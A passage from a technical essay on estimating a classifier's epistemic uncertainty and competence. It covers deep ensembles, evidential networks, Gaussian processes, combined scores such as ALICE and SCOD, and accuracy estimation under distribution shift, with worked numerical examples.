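If two networks each give a label a probability of 0.5, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic uncertainty, which is the difference between the two, is zero. If one network gives the label 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.92 bits. The input is ambiguous to both networks in the first case, while in the second they confidently predict different labels.

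Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that an exact Bayesian version of this quantity eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, so doubling the data should halve it. They assume that one of the candidate models is correct and that enough data would identify its parameters, but acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

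### The hole at small dataset sizes

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) compared vision models trained on a full dataset with models trained on parts of it. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose on images from unrelated datasets, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tried much smaller training sets. They trained an ensemble of ten copies of ResNet18, a standard image network, on subsets of CIFAR-10 and averaged its epistemic uncertainty over the test images. From about 1,000 training images upwards, uncertainty fell as they added data, as expected, but below that it rose. With large training sets, uncertainty was clearly higher for misclassified test images than for correctly classified ones. With small training sets, where mistakes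 were most common, uncertainty was much the same for both groups, so it was little help in finding the mistakes.

Fellaji and Pennerath then also varied the size of the network, using a simpler design with two hidden layers. On handwritten digits, more data always reduced a given network's uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was low for large networks trained on little data, where it should have been highest. They call this region the hole. In it, the ensembles were less uncertain about photographs of house numbers, a kind of image they had not been trained on, than about the CIFAR-10 test images. Using this estimate to detect unfamiliar images would have been less accurate than guessing. The same thing happened with small networks trained on a lot of data, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain.

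The formula suggests why epistemic uncertainty can be low after hardly any experience as well as after a lot. Suppose ten networks have learned almost nothing, and each assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of ten classes. They agree perfectly, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero and the formula attributes all the doubt to noise in the data. A little training makes their predictions differ, which raises the estimate, and further training brings the predictions together, which lowers it again.

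Rosso, Rossi and colleagues report a more regular pattern in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025). Across several network designs and estimation methods, uncertainty mostly fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by the same proportion. This doesn't contradict the hole, because their main CIFAR-10 experiments used at least 12,500 images, a quarter of the training data.

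They also found exceptions. Epistemic uncertainty rose with more data when they combined dropout with a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect. It stayed flat when they fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, however many examples they used. They suspect the enormous amount of pretraining data had already settled most of what the model could express. If so, a developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model cannot use this estimate to tell whether 100 examples of a new task are enough.

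### Larger networks and the conflictual loss

Fellaji and colleagues add a second requirement, which is that a more flexible model should be more uncertain given the same data, because it can fit that data in more ways. Both requirements hold in simple cases. For Bayesian linear regression with *m* uncorrelated features, they calculate an average epistemic uncertainty of

*m* / (1/σ₀² + *n*/σ²),

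where σ₀² is the variance of the prior on each weight and σ² is the variance of the noise. If both variances are 1 and there are ten features, the uncertainty is 0.1 after 99 examples and 0.01 after 999. With 20 features, it is twice as high.

To see whether neural networks behave this way, they trained networks of increasing size on increasing shares of three image datasets, from 0.5% to 100%. Each larger training set contained the smaller ones. They recorded how often moving to a larger training set reduced average uncertainty on test images.

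| Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| Ensemble with conflictual loss | 100% | 97% | 98% |

Label smoothing trains a network on slightly less certain labels, which pushes every prediction towards the same even split between classes. This makes disagreement rarer when data is scarce, which is probably why label smoothing did worst.

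The plain ensembles did even worse on model size. Moving to a smaller network should have reduced their uncertainty, but it never did on the digits, and it did in only 15% to 17% of cases on the other two datasets. Disagreement is therefore a poor way to compare the experience of two classifiers, because a large network's ensemble may show less disagreement than a small one's after the same training.

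Kirsch (2024) offers a possible explanation in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. If several ensembles each average the predictions of many networks, random differences cancel out and the averages become nearly identical. Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into ensembles of different sizes and found that larger ensembles disagreed with each other far less about photographs of house numbers. A wide network may average over its many internal parts in a similar way. In networks trained on digits, greater width reduced disagreement without changing accuracy, although disagreement became slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing. An uncertainty estimate can therefore remain useful for ranking inputs even as its absolute level loses meaning.

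The effect of size varies. Rosso and colleagues found that uncertainty fell with size in vision transformers but rose with size, as expected, in ResNets trained with one Bayesian method.

The repair that Fellaji and colleagues propose, the *conflictual loss*, makes each network in the ensemble slightly favour a different class. A network assigned to class *c* minimises

−Σ (log P(*y* | *x*) + λ log P(*c* | *x*)),

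where the sum runs over the training examples and *y* is the correct label. They set λ to 0.05, which has the same effect as adding one invented example of class *c* for every 20 real ones. When there is little real data, the ten networks lean towards ten different answers, and the hole disappears. The new ensembles also met the requirement on model size in at least 96% of cases, which Fellaji and colleagues had not designed them to do and cannot fully explain.

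The repair also keeps the ensemble's uncertainty from falling to zero. The number of invented examples grows in proportion to the number of real ones, so their share of the training data never shrinks. Even when an image's label is certain, a perfectly trained network gives the class it was assigned a probability of 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. With ten classes, the ensemble's uncertainty therefore levels off at about 4% of its maximum.

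Passing the test also did not make the estimate better at finding errors. The repaired ensembles scored 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points below the plain ones at separating correct labels from mistakes on all three datasets. They were better at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 and house numbers but worse on digits. A developer could make any estimate pass by dividing it by the size of the training set, so passing is a minimum requirement and little evidence that an estimate is useful.

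### What makes an ensemble disagree

The members of a deep ensemble all learn from the same data, so only randomness in training can make them differ. But an ideal estimate of epistemic uncertainty would also reflect how much the classifier would have changed if the developer had happened to collect different examples. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) separated these two sources of uncertainty, and argued that a developer should work on the training procedure if randomness in training dominates and collect more data otherwise.

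Jain and Bates measured both sources of disagreement, the random seeds and the training data. For CIFAR-10, they made 25 versions of the training data by giving the examples random weights, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap. On each version, they trained 25 networks with different seeds. The total disagreement is the sum of the disagreement between networks trained on the same version, which comes from the seeds, and the disagreement between the averages of the 25 groups, which comes from the data.

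Seeds contributed more than the data in all four tasks. The data's contribution was about 0.11 times that of the seeds on CIFAR-10, 0.30 times on ImageNet, 0.37 times for news articles and 0.66 times for skin lesions. An ordinary deep ensemble captured the seed component well. Its estimates were 84% to 98% as large as that component and ranked inputs almost identically.

The skin-lesion task had 900 training images, by far the fewest of the four. Its ratio of 0.66 means that an ordinary ensemble misses about 40% of the estimated total on that task. Ensembles plausibly miss more when data is scarce, but the four tasks differed in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't prove it.

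Jain and Bates suggest that enlarging the ensemble may make predictions less uncertain than adding data would. This is reasonable when the networks disagree because of noise in the training procedure, since averaging more of them makes the combined prediction steadier. But disagreement that arises from randomness in training can also be a sign of missing data.

In Young's example, the training data contains no inputs of kind 1. Suppose the random seed determines which label a network gives them. Reweighting the training data cannot change that label, so Jain and Bates's method would attribute all the disagreement among networks to the seeds. Enlarging the ensemble would bring its predicted probability closer to one half, although a single labelled example of kind 1 would show the correct label.

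High disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself show that the classifier needs more data. To test this, one can train a second ensemble on half of the data and compare how much the members of each ensemble disagree on the inputs of interest. If disagreement is much lower with the full dataset, more data of the same kind will probably help. If it is similar, either the training procedure is noisy or the dataset has no relevant examples. Labelling a few inputs like the doubtful ones and retraining can distinguish these explanations.

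### Errors that all members share

Low disagreement is harder to interpret because the formula measures only differences between the members. In the parable about tanks, ten networks could all learn to measure brightness and then confidently give the same wrong label.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) study this limit in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. A language model is a kind of classifier, since it chooses the next piece of text from a fixed vocabulary. They measured how much combining the models' predictions reduced the average loss, and call this reduction the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. The invisible part is the error that remains after combining, excluding error due to unpredictability in the text itself.

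The visible part fell slowly as model size increased. The fitted laws imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces it by 17% to 37%. In the models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves, it also changed little with more data after an early phase, although under the 1/*n* rule each doubling of the data should have halved it. They argue that the trends Rosso and colleagues found also describe only the visible part.

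They leave open the possibility that ensembles are useful for large models. The part of the uncertainty that disagreement misses shrinks faster than the visible part as models grow, so disagreement should reveal a growing share of the total. The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how unpredictable text is. At the larger sizes they tested, disagreement predicted where a single model differed from a stronger one better than the entropy of the single model's prediction did.

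Many developers save money on an ensemble by training one network most of the way, then making several copies that finish training separately. These copies may agree because they share a history, regardless of how much experience they have with the input. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that copies made halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement that fully independent models would show, and copies made with 10% of training left lose about 82%. Copies fine-tuned with LoRA, a common technique that trains only a small set of added weights, disagreed even less.

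Training an ensemble's members to disagree doesn't necessarily help. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty for agreement during training, disagreement rose mostly because each model got worse, and the combined prediction hardly improved.

### Evidential networks

*Evidential networks* are an attempt to estimate uncertainty with one network and a single calculation per input. For each class, the network outputs an amount of evidence that is zero or larger. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible different class probabilities are. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, explain how such a network separates belief in each class from an "uncertainty mass" that represents "I don't know". In the standard version,

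probability of class *k* = α*ₖ*/*S*  and  uncertainty mass = *K*/*S*,

where α*ₖ* is the parameter for class *k*, *K* is the number of classes and *S* is the sum of the parameters.

With two classes, the parameters (9, 1) and (900, 100) both give the first class a probability of 0.9. The uncertainty mass is 2/10, or 0.2, for the first pair and 2/1,000, or 0.002, for the second. If the parameters came from counting, (9, 1) would mean eight examples of the first class and none of the second, added to the 1 that each class starts with. An evidential network therefore seems able to distinguish nine correct labels out of ten from 900 out of 1,000, which a single probability cannot do.

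But the network doesn't count anything. It learns to output these numbers by minimising a loss, which typically combines the error of its predictions with a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the starting distribution. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out what a network would output if it minimised a common form of this loss perfectly. If *p*ₖ is the true probability of class *k* for an input, the result is

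α*ₖ* = 1 + *p*ₖ/λ.

This formula does not include the size of the training set. For an input with a true probability of 0.9, a λ of 0.01 gives the parameters (91, 11) and an uncertainty mass of 0.02. Reducing λ to 0.001 gives (901, 101) and an uncertainty mass of 0.002, so the developer has increased the apparent evidence about tenfold by changing one setting.

A Bayesian adds up examples, so 1,000 similar cases provide a hundred times as much evidence as ten. The evidential loss in effect treats each label as if the network had observed it 1/λ times. When many examples have similar inputs, the network learns the average of these counts rather than their sum. More data can make the estimate of *p*ₖ more accurate, but it doesn't increase the total evidence.

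Shen and colleagues confirmed this by training evidential networks on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy improved with more data, but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. Fellaji and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because the uncertainty of their evidential networks fell in 88% to 92% of the steps to a larger training set. However, they counted every decrease, however small. Their smallest training sets were also very small, whereas the formula describes a network trained on unlimited data.

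Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, describe the uncertainty estimates from evidential deep learning as relative rather than absolute, which means they may rank inputs sensibly without showing how much the network knows about any of them. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, show that the functions used to keep evidence from being negative can create regions of zero evidence, where the network can't learn from its training examples. They add a term to the loss to correct this.

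Defenders now mostly accept the central criticism but dispute what follows from it. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, agree that the uncertainty mass doesn't fall to zero even with infinite data. They interpret it as "distributional" uncertainty, which is doubt about an input's class probabilities when the network's weights are taken as fixed. They support this by showing that the mass closely follows two established measures of that doubt. But all three are calculated from the same Dirichlet parameters and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*S*, so close agreement was almost inevitable.

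Their results on unfamiliar images are better evidence that the method is useful. When they used the uncertainty mass to separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers, their version scored 92.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 85.0 for the best earlier evidential method, although its score varied considerably between runs. On the harder task of separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, it scored 85.4, below the earlier method's 87.7. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) makes a more modest claim for evidential learning, using it as a heuristic that cannot measure epistemic uncertainty exactly but can still give a reasonable indication of it.

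Success at detecting unfamiliar images also fits the critics' account. Shen and colleagues found that whenever they reduced λ, which raises the total evidence for familiar images, detection on CIFAR-10 improved. They conclude that evidential networks work as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The uncertainty mass is therefore useful for some purposes, but a value of 0.002 doesn't mean that the network has learned from 1,000 relevant examples.

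Some versions try to base the counts on actual training examples. PostNet estimates how densely each class's training examples lie around the input in the network's internal representation, then multiplies that density by the number of examples in the class. But Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage on real images, and reported that the density estimates can fail even with a moderate number of dimensions. The training loss still pulls the total count towards the same fixed target.

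Their own solution uses an ensemble. They train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of the ensemble's predictions. This network's uncertainty does fall with more data, and it was among the best methods at detecting both unfamiliar images and mistakes. The final network is quick to use, but the developer has to train all the others first.

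### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* makes uncertainty depend on the location of the training data by construction. The developer chooses a function *k*(*x*, *x*′) that says how strongly the scores at two inputs should be related. A common choice is exp(−(*x* − *x*′)²/2ℓ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and fades to zero as they move apart. The length scale, ℓ, sets how quickly it fades. When the process predicts numbers, the variance of its estimate at a new input *x* is

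*k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**k**,

where **k** lists the relation between *x* and each training example, **K** lists the relation between every pair of training examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

Suppose all *n* training examples lie at the same point, and both ℓ and σ² are 1. The variance at distance *d* from that point is then

1 − exp(−*d*²) × *n*/(*n* + 1).

At the point where the examples lie, the variance is 0.09 after ten examples and 0.001 after 1,000. At a distance of 1, it is 0.67 after ten examples and 0.63 after 1,000, and more examples at the same point would never bring it below 0.63. At a distance of 3, it stays above 0.999. The variance depends on both how many examples there are and how close they lie, so it shows when more of the same data would be useless.

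Adding an example can never raise this variance. Rosso and colleagues recall the same result for Bayesian linear regression, which is a Gaussian process with a particular choice of *k*. The result holds at every input, not just on average, because the formula depends on the positions of the training examples but not on their labels. Leaving out the labels is also a limitation, since a label that contradicts all the others nearby should make a learner less sure. The exact formula does not apply to classification, so the developer needs an approximation in which the labels do have some influence.

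The guarantee also depends on the choice of *k*. If ℓ is 2 instead of 1, the lowest possible variance at a distance of 1 drops from 0.63 to 0.22 with the same data. Developers usually fit ℓ to the training data, so new examples can change ℓ and raise the variance. As with any measure of distance, a Gaussian process that compares images by the wrong features will assign low variance to the wrong images.

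The other drawback is computation. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that predictions for infinitely wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes, require matrices with a row and a column for every training example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up about 20 gigabytes at standard precision; for the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, it would take up about 13 terabytes. Doubling the data quadruples the memory needed, and solving the equations directly takes about eight times as long. Faster approximations summarise the data with a smaller set of points, but may lose some detail about where the examples lie.

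A more uncertain model can make better predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of graph neural networks, which process linked items. The members agreed closely even on shifted data, where their errors grew, and combining them improved a standard score for probabilistic predictions by less than 3%. On one dataset, PEMS, a Gaussian process adapted to linked data was much more uncertain than the ensemble, and its predictions scored better.

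## Can conviction and experience be combined in one score?

A developer can combine conviction and experience in one score by multiplying the chance that a label is right on a familiar input by the chance that the input is familiar. The score is only as reliable as those two estimates, and at least one of them usually comes from a second model, which also needs experience.

### The ALICE score

The ALICE score is Rajendran and LeVine's estimate of competence, the probability that the error on an input is below the user's tolerance. Let *D* stand for the event that the input comes from the same source as the training data. Competence then splits into two parts:

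P(*D*) × P(tolerable error | *D*) + P(not *D*) × P(tolerable error | not *D*).

The training data gives no information about how the classifier performs on unfamiliar inputs, so Rajendran and LeVine set the last probability to zero. What remains is a lower bound:

competence ≥ P(*D*) × (sum of P(label | *D*) over the labels for which the error would be tolerable).

To find the tolerable labels, the program assumes that each label in turn is correct and computes the error of the classifier's output. A second classifier, usually a logistic regression, estimates the probability of each label from the penultimate layer of the network being evaluated. To compute P(*D*), the program measures the input's Mahalanobis distance from each class, finds the share of training examples that lie further from that class, and keeps the largest share.

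Suppose the bird classifier from the earlier example labels a photograph as one of two species of gull. The second classifier gives that species 0.5, the other gull 0.4 and all other birds 0.1. A user who only needs the family can tolerate either gull, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If 60% of the training examples lie further from the closest class than this photograph does, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. For a user who needs the exact species, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

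Rajendran and LeVine treat the classifier as incompetent on everything unfamiliar because they would rather underrate a competent classifier than overrate an incompetent one. If this classifier's errors were tolerable on half of the unfamiliar inputs, its competence would be 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, and if they were tolerable on all of them, it could be as high as 0.94. A classifier that learned from handwritten letters and also reads typed ones well would get unfairly low scores.

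The bound also fails if either estimate is too high. The 0.6 is also not really a probability. The chance that an input is familiar depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the system receives. If it never receives any, the chance is 1, even for an input at the edge of its class. A percentile computed from the training data can't reflect this.

Rajendran and LeVine tested the score in 2019 on the image networks of the time. They measured average precision, which shows how consistently a score ranks inputs with tolerable errors above the rest. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the share of inputs with tolerable errors.

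One experiment removed 95% of the training images for five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving about 250 in each, and tested the network on the usual test set. For the five complete classes, ALICE, the Trust Score and the softmax probability predicted competence about equally well. For the five depleted classes, only ALICE still predicted competence, and it could no longer do so without its check on which labels would be tolerable.

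In another experiment, 10% of the test images came from CIFAR-10 and 90% were house numbers, which were not in the network's training data. Average precision was 0.87 for ALICE, 0.52 for the Trust Score and 0.46 for softmax, compared with 0.10 for a random ranking. With the proportions reversed, all three scored at least 0.97, but a random ranking would get 0.90.

The result for the 10/90 mix shows that the Mahalanobis percentile separates two very different collections of images, but it doesn't test the product as a combined score. Rajendran and LeVine counted the network as competent on every CIFAR-10 image, even those it mislabelled, so every label on its list was tolerable, the sum was always 1, and ALICE equalled the percentile.

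### When a better classifier judges a worse one

Rajendran and LeVine trained a small network on handwritten digits for a single iteration. It was only 12% accurate, yet ALICE predicted its competence with an average precision of 0.999, compared with 0.505 for the Trust Score and 0.049 for softmax.

The second classifier probably explains most of this. On the same digits, a logistic regression trained directly on the images is about 95% accurate. The one in ALICE worked from the weak network's hidden layer instead. Rajendran and LeVine don't report its accuracy, but it was very likely far above 12%. If the weak network labels a digit "3" and the logistic regression gives "7" a probability of 0.95, the score for "3" can be at most 0.05. In effect, the score checks the weak network's labels against another classifier's, which are probably more accurate. A developer who has a much more accurate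 second classifier should use its labels and discard the weak network.

Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. When Rajendran and LeVine judged each label simply as right or wrong, the Trust Score did slightly better than ALICE on a similarly poor digit network (0.996 against 0.984). The Trust Score in effect checks the label against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is good at recognising digits.

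Another test used a logistic regression on artificial data with overlapping classes. The classifier and its judge were the same kind of model, and the average precision of ALICE and softmax never differed by more than 0.001.

On CIFAR-100, ALICE's advantage shrank as the network improved. After one pass through the training data, ALICE scored 0.723 and softmax 0.537. After 100 passes, ALICE scored 0.809, the Trust Score 0.807 and softmax 0.795. Rajendran and LeVine attribute this to falling uncertainty about the model. The advantage also shrinks because the network's last layer applies softmax to weighted sums of the penultimate layer's outputs, as a logistic regression does. Once training has fitted that layer well, the second classifier is nearly a copy of it.

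The more mistakes two classifiers share, the less their agreement tells us about whether a label is right. Suppose two classifiers choose between two labels and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a label on which they agree is right 98.8% of the time. If half of each classifier's mistakes are shared, this falls to 94.4%. If they make all the same mistakes, they always agree and are right 90% of the time, so the second classifier adds no information.

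A second classifier that learns from the same examples and internal features as the first will probably share many of its mistakes. Li and colleagues' network, for example, represented dogs and cats almost identically. If a dog's representation got a familiarity of 0.9 and the second classifier gave "cat" a probability of 0.95, ALICE would report a competence of about 0.86. The true competence is zero, because "dog" is not one of the labels.

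### Multiplying or adding

*PaRCE* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) uses the same lower bound without a second classifier. It multiplies the classifier's highest probability by an estimate of how familiar the image is. The estimate comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder usually reconstructs images less accurately when they are unlike its training data. Pohland and Tomlin adjust the estimate until the average score on held-out familiar images matches the classifier's accuracy on them.

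One of their tests used a network trained on images of an uninhabited moon, with images of an inhabited moon as the unfamiliar ones. The product separated correctly labelled images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.76 for conviction alone. It was worse than conviction at separating correct labels from mistakes on familiar images (0.87 against 0.91). The pattern was the same on photographs of a park, where the product scored 0.98 against 0.69 for unfamiliar images and 0.58 against 0.67 for mistakes. On speed-limit signs, the product matched conviction on both tasks.

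Multiplying by familiarity can make mistakes on familiar images harder to find, because it adjusts their ranking according to how well the autoencoder reconstructs them, which may have little to do with whether their labels are right.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, work out the best way for a system to reject both unfamiliar inputs and likely mistakes. They prove that it should add the two risks, and label the inputs for which this sum is lowest:

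*s* = *r* + *g* × α*t*/(1 − α).

Here *r* is the expected error if the input is familiar, and *g* is how much more common an input like it is among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones. The user sets *t*, the share of familiar inputs that the system must accept, and α, the relative penalty for accepting an unfamiliar one.

Suppose *t* is 0.9. One input is easy to label but somewhat unusual, with an expected error of 0.05 and a *g* of 0.5. Another is ordinary but ambiguous, with an expected error of 0.4 and a *g* of 0.05. If α is 0.5, their sums are 0.50 and 0.445, so the system should accept the ambiguous input first. If α is 0.1, the sums are 0.10 and 0.405, so it should accept the unusual input first. A fixed product of two probabilities would rank the inputs the same way for both values of α.

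Combining the two risks greatly reduced error in Franc and colleagues' ImageNet tests. On a hard set of unfamiliar images, the weighted error, averaged across acceptance rates, was 17.5% for conviction alone, 14.3% for *g* alone and 6.4% for their sum. An earlier formula that multiplies two scores also gave 14.3%.

However, Franc and colleagues estimated *g* from an unlabelled mixture that already contained unfamiliar images of the kind they tested on. They also prove that no method that learns only from familiar data is guaranteed to come close to the best rule for every kind of unfamiliar input. ALICE and PaRCE instead assume that unfamiliar inputs lie far from every class or are hard to reconstruct.

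### Counting neighbours that match

Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds experience into the calculation that turns raw scores into probabilities. Schmaltz, who works at the company Reexpress AI, first posted the method in 2025. The probability of category *i* is

(2 + *q*)^(*d* × *z*ᵢ) / (sum of (2 + *q*)^(*d* × *z*ₖ) over all categories *k*),

where *z*ᵢ is the raw score of category *i*.

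To find *q*, the program goes through the training examples from the nearest outwards, counting them until it reaches one that the classifier labelled incorrectly or labelled differently from the new input. The distance term, *d*, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the distance from the new input to its nearest training example. It is 0 when that distance is greater than the same measurement for any input in a separate calibration set.

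Suppose one of two categories leads the other by 2 in raw score. Ordinary softmax turns this lead into a probability of 0.88. If *d* is 0.5, the new formula gives 0.67 with no matching neighbours, 0.92 with ten and 0.99 with 100. If *d* falls to 0.1, even 100 matching neighbours give only 0.72, and if *d* is 0, the probability is 0.5. In effect, the method applies temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input.

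The count does not fully measure experience, because it stops at the first mistake. Classifier A got nine of ten similar cases right, and B got 900 of 1,000. If the mistakes fall at random among the neighbours, the average count is 4.5 for A and 8.9 for B. B has a hundred times as many relevant examples but only about twice the count. The count keeps growing with the amount of data only where the classifier makes almost no mistakes.

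The count also includes the classifier's own training examples, so memorised labels can inflate it. Schmaltz reduces this risk by setting the final cut-offs on the calibration data. The program looks for a minimum count above which roughly 95% of the calibration examples in each category receive a probability of at least 0.95 for their true label. If it finds none, the system abstains on everything.

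Schmaltz tested the method on two open language models, Phi-3.5 and Mixtral, by training a small added network on each model's internal representations. One task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the other was to judge whether statements were true. The target was 95% accuracy on accepted inputs. The harder tests replaced the reviews with social media posts, and the statements built from templates with statements written by a language model. The table shows results for Phi-3.5, where each of the other methods also used a similar small network.

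| Method | Film reviews: accuracy (accepted) | Social media posts | New statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99% (84%) | 85% (9%) | 87% (41%) |
| Temperature scaling | 99% (83%) | 87% (7%) | 88% (36%) |
| Conformal prediction | 98% (90%) | 68% (32%) | 79% (52%) |
| Bayesian last layer | 99% (82%) | 94% (7%) | 88% (38%) |
| Similarity-Distance-Magnitude | 99% (68%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (12%) |

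Schmaltz's method was the only one that met the overall target on all three, but it did so by rejecting nearly everything unfamiliar. The same network would have labelled 88% of the 4,750 posts correctly if it had accepted them all, so the system withheld more than 4,000 correct labels. The perfect scores also rest on few cases. The system accepted 12% of the statements, or about 29, and an error rate of nearly 10% could still produce no mistakes in 29 cases. With Mixtral, the system rejected every statement at the 95% target. When Schmaltz lowered the target to 94%, it accepted 19% of them and was right on 96% of those.

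The neighbour count is useful on familiar data. With Phi-3.5 and a simple cut-off of 0.95, a score using distance without the count accepted 54% of the film reviews, while a score using both accepted 81%, at the same 99% accuracy.

A developer can also add labelled examples later without retraining. These can change *q* and *d*, and therefore the probability, but not the chosen label. However, the method must store a representation of every training example for comparison, and it can't detect when the correct labels for familiar inputs have changed.

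Schmaltz also describes a more cautious version that subtracts an allowance from *d*, which shrinks as the number of comparable calibration examples grows. At the 95% level, the allowance is about 0.14 for 100 examples and 0.04 for 1,000. The main experiments don't use this version, although it reflects the amount of evidence more directly than *q* does.

### Predicting whether a self-assessment is right

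A developer can train another model to learn how to combine conviction and experience instead of choosing a formula. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) did this for robots in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*. Their robots already had a model that estimated the chance of completing a task, based on whether the assumptions behind the robot's software still held. They added a random forest to make what they call a second-level assessment, a prediction of whether the first assessment was right.

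The random forest uses four numbers: the average distance to the nearest examples in the first model's training data, the probability the first model gave its prediction, the share of the expected cost already spent, and the share of the task completed. Cao and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach its charger and on a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks. Some trials included camera faults.

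In the navigation task, none of the four numbers alone predicted whether the assessment was correct with an AUROC above 0.69, but together they reached 0.94. In the robot arm task, all four together reached 0.948. Leaving out distance reduced this to 0.912, but leaving out the stated probability reduced it only to 0.941, so the model's conviction added little to the other three numbers in that task.

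The random forest was also well calibrated. Its calibration error was 0.7% for navigation and 2.6% for the arm, compared with 9.2% and 24.4% for the original model. A standard recalibration of the original model did equally well on navigation, so better calibration alone is not a strong reason to add another model.

The random forest needed labelled examples that the original model had not learned from, 13,494 of them for navigation. Cao and colleagues also tried training the original model on these examples instead. Its AUROC for separating successes from failures rose from 0.916 to 0.985 on navigation and from 0.774 to 0.886 with the arm. The random forest scored 0.939 and 0.948 on a different task, predicting whether an assessment was right, so these figures don't show which use of the data is better. They do show that the original model could also have improved by learning from the examples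 used to train its judge.

This leads to a regress. The random forest outputs another probability, which doesn't show how many similar cases it is based on. If a robot meets fog for the first time, the large distance to its training data may lower the random forest's rating. But the forest can only have learned how much to lower it from earlier unfamiliar cases, which may have been nothing like fog. A third model could check the random forest, but it would need experience of its own.

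Better classifiers make this problem harder, because a judge has to learn from the classifier's mistakes. Cao and colleagues trained the random forest for the robot arm on 2,405 examples. A 99% accurate classifier would make only about 24 mistakes on that many examples. Collecting 300 mistakes would take about 30,000 labelled examples. But a judge that uses four numbers may need far less data than a classifier that has to interpret an image.

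A developer can end the regress without another model by checking a random sample of the labels that the last model in the chain rated as trustworthy. If all of them are correct, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate, but this bound holds only for inputs from the same source as the sample.

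## What can unlabelled operational data reveal about a classifier's accuracy?

Unlabelled data can't reveal a classifier's accuracy by itself, because the same inputs can have different correct labels. Suppose a classifier marks 30% of its operational inputs positive and is right on 95% of the rest. Its accuracy is 93.5% if its positive labels are right 90% of the time, but 84.5% if they are right only 60% of the time. The inputs and the classifier's outputs are identical in both cases, so a method that uses nothing else must give the same estimate for both. That estimate will be off by at least 4.5 percentage points in at least one case.

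Unlabelled operational data, however plentiful, cannot reveal an arbitrary classifier's accuracy without further assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this even when the distribution of the labelled source data and the frequency of each operational input are known perfectly. The assumptions must settle the probability of every label for every input, because if two sets of probabilities remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. Those probabilities also give the best label for every input, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Every practical method has to assume that something measured on labelled data still holds in use.

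### Three kinds of shift

*Covariate shift* changes how common different inputs are, but not how probable each label is for a given input. *Label shift* changes how common the classes are, but not what the inputs within each class look like. *Concept drift* changes the relation between inputs and labels, as in the earlier example of the spammers.

Garg and colleagues show that the first two can produce the same unlabelled data but different accuracies. Suppose a classifier labels a patient ill if their scan shows a spot. In the labelled data, half the patients are ill, and spots appear on the scans of 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. At a new clinic, only 36% of scans show a spot, compared with 60% in the labelled data.

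If this is covariate shift, a patient with a spot still has a 75% chance of being ill, and a patient with a clear scan still has an 87.5% chance of being healthy. Accuracy rises to 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875, or 83%. If it is label shift, spots still appear in 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so only 10% of the new patients are ill. Accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 72%, and three quarters of the patients labelled ill are healthy.

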